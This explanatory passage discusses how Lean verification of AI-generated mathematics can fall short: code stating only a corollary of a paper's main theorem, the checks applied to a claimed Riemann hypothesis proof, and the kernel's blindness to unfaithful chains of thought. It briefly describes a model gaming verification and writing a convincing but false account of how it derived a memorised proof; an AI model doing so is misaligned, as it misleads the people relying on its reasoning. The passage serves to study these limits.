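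A formal proof can also be correct but cover less than the accompanying paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, the code does not state the paper's main theorem in about 38 of 290 cases. For example, one paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code in these cases stated the main theorem.

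### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had made it with Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed the next day that it was correct. They had checked four things:

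1. **The statement.** Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined.
2. **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. **The match.** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly this statement.
4. **The proof.** Several kernels accepted it, including con-leche. They checked a plain data file that could not run any code, so a malicious command in the original could not interfere.

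These checks cover all three places where gaming can remain. They were easier to apply here than in training because there was only one statement, and experts had examined it before the proof existed. A training set with thousands of automatically translated problems gets far less scrutiny.

### What a formal proof leaves unanswered

A valid formal proof doesn't show that a written solution to the same problem is sound. Suppose a model tests n² + n for three values, declares that the pattern always holds, and attaches a Lean proof by induction. The theorem is true, but the written argument doesn't establish it. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines an earlier set of results. An OpenAI model produced the arguments, people wrote the papers with its help, and the model then translated the results into Lean. The audit therefore treats the connection between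 each paper and its formal proof as something that also needs checking.

For the Riemann hypothesis, there was no readable paper to compare. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The checks show that the hypothesis is true, but not why.

The kernel also does not test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. A model might remember a proof from its training data and write a convincing account of how it worked the proof out. The kernel would still accept the proof, because it checks nothing else. A leaked answer is less useful here than under an outcome reward, because the model still has to prove that the answer is right, but a leaked proof would pass.
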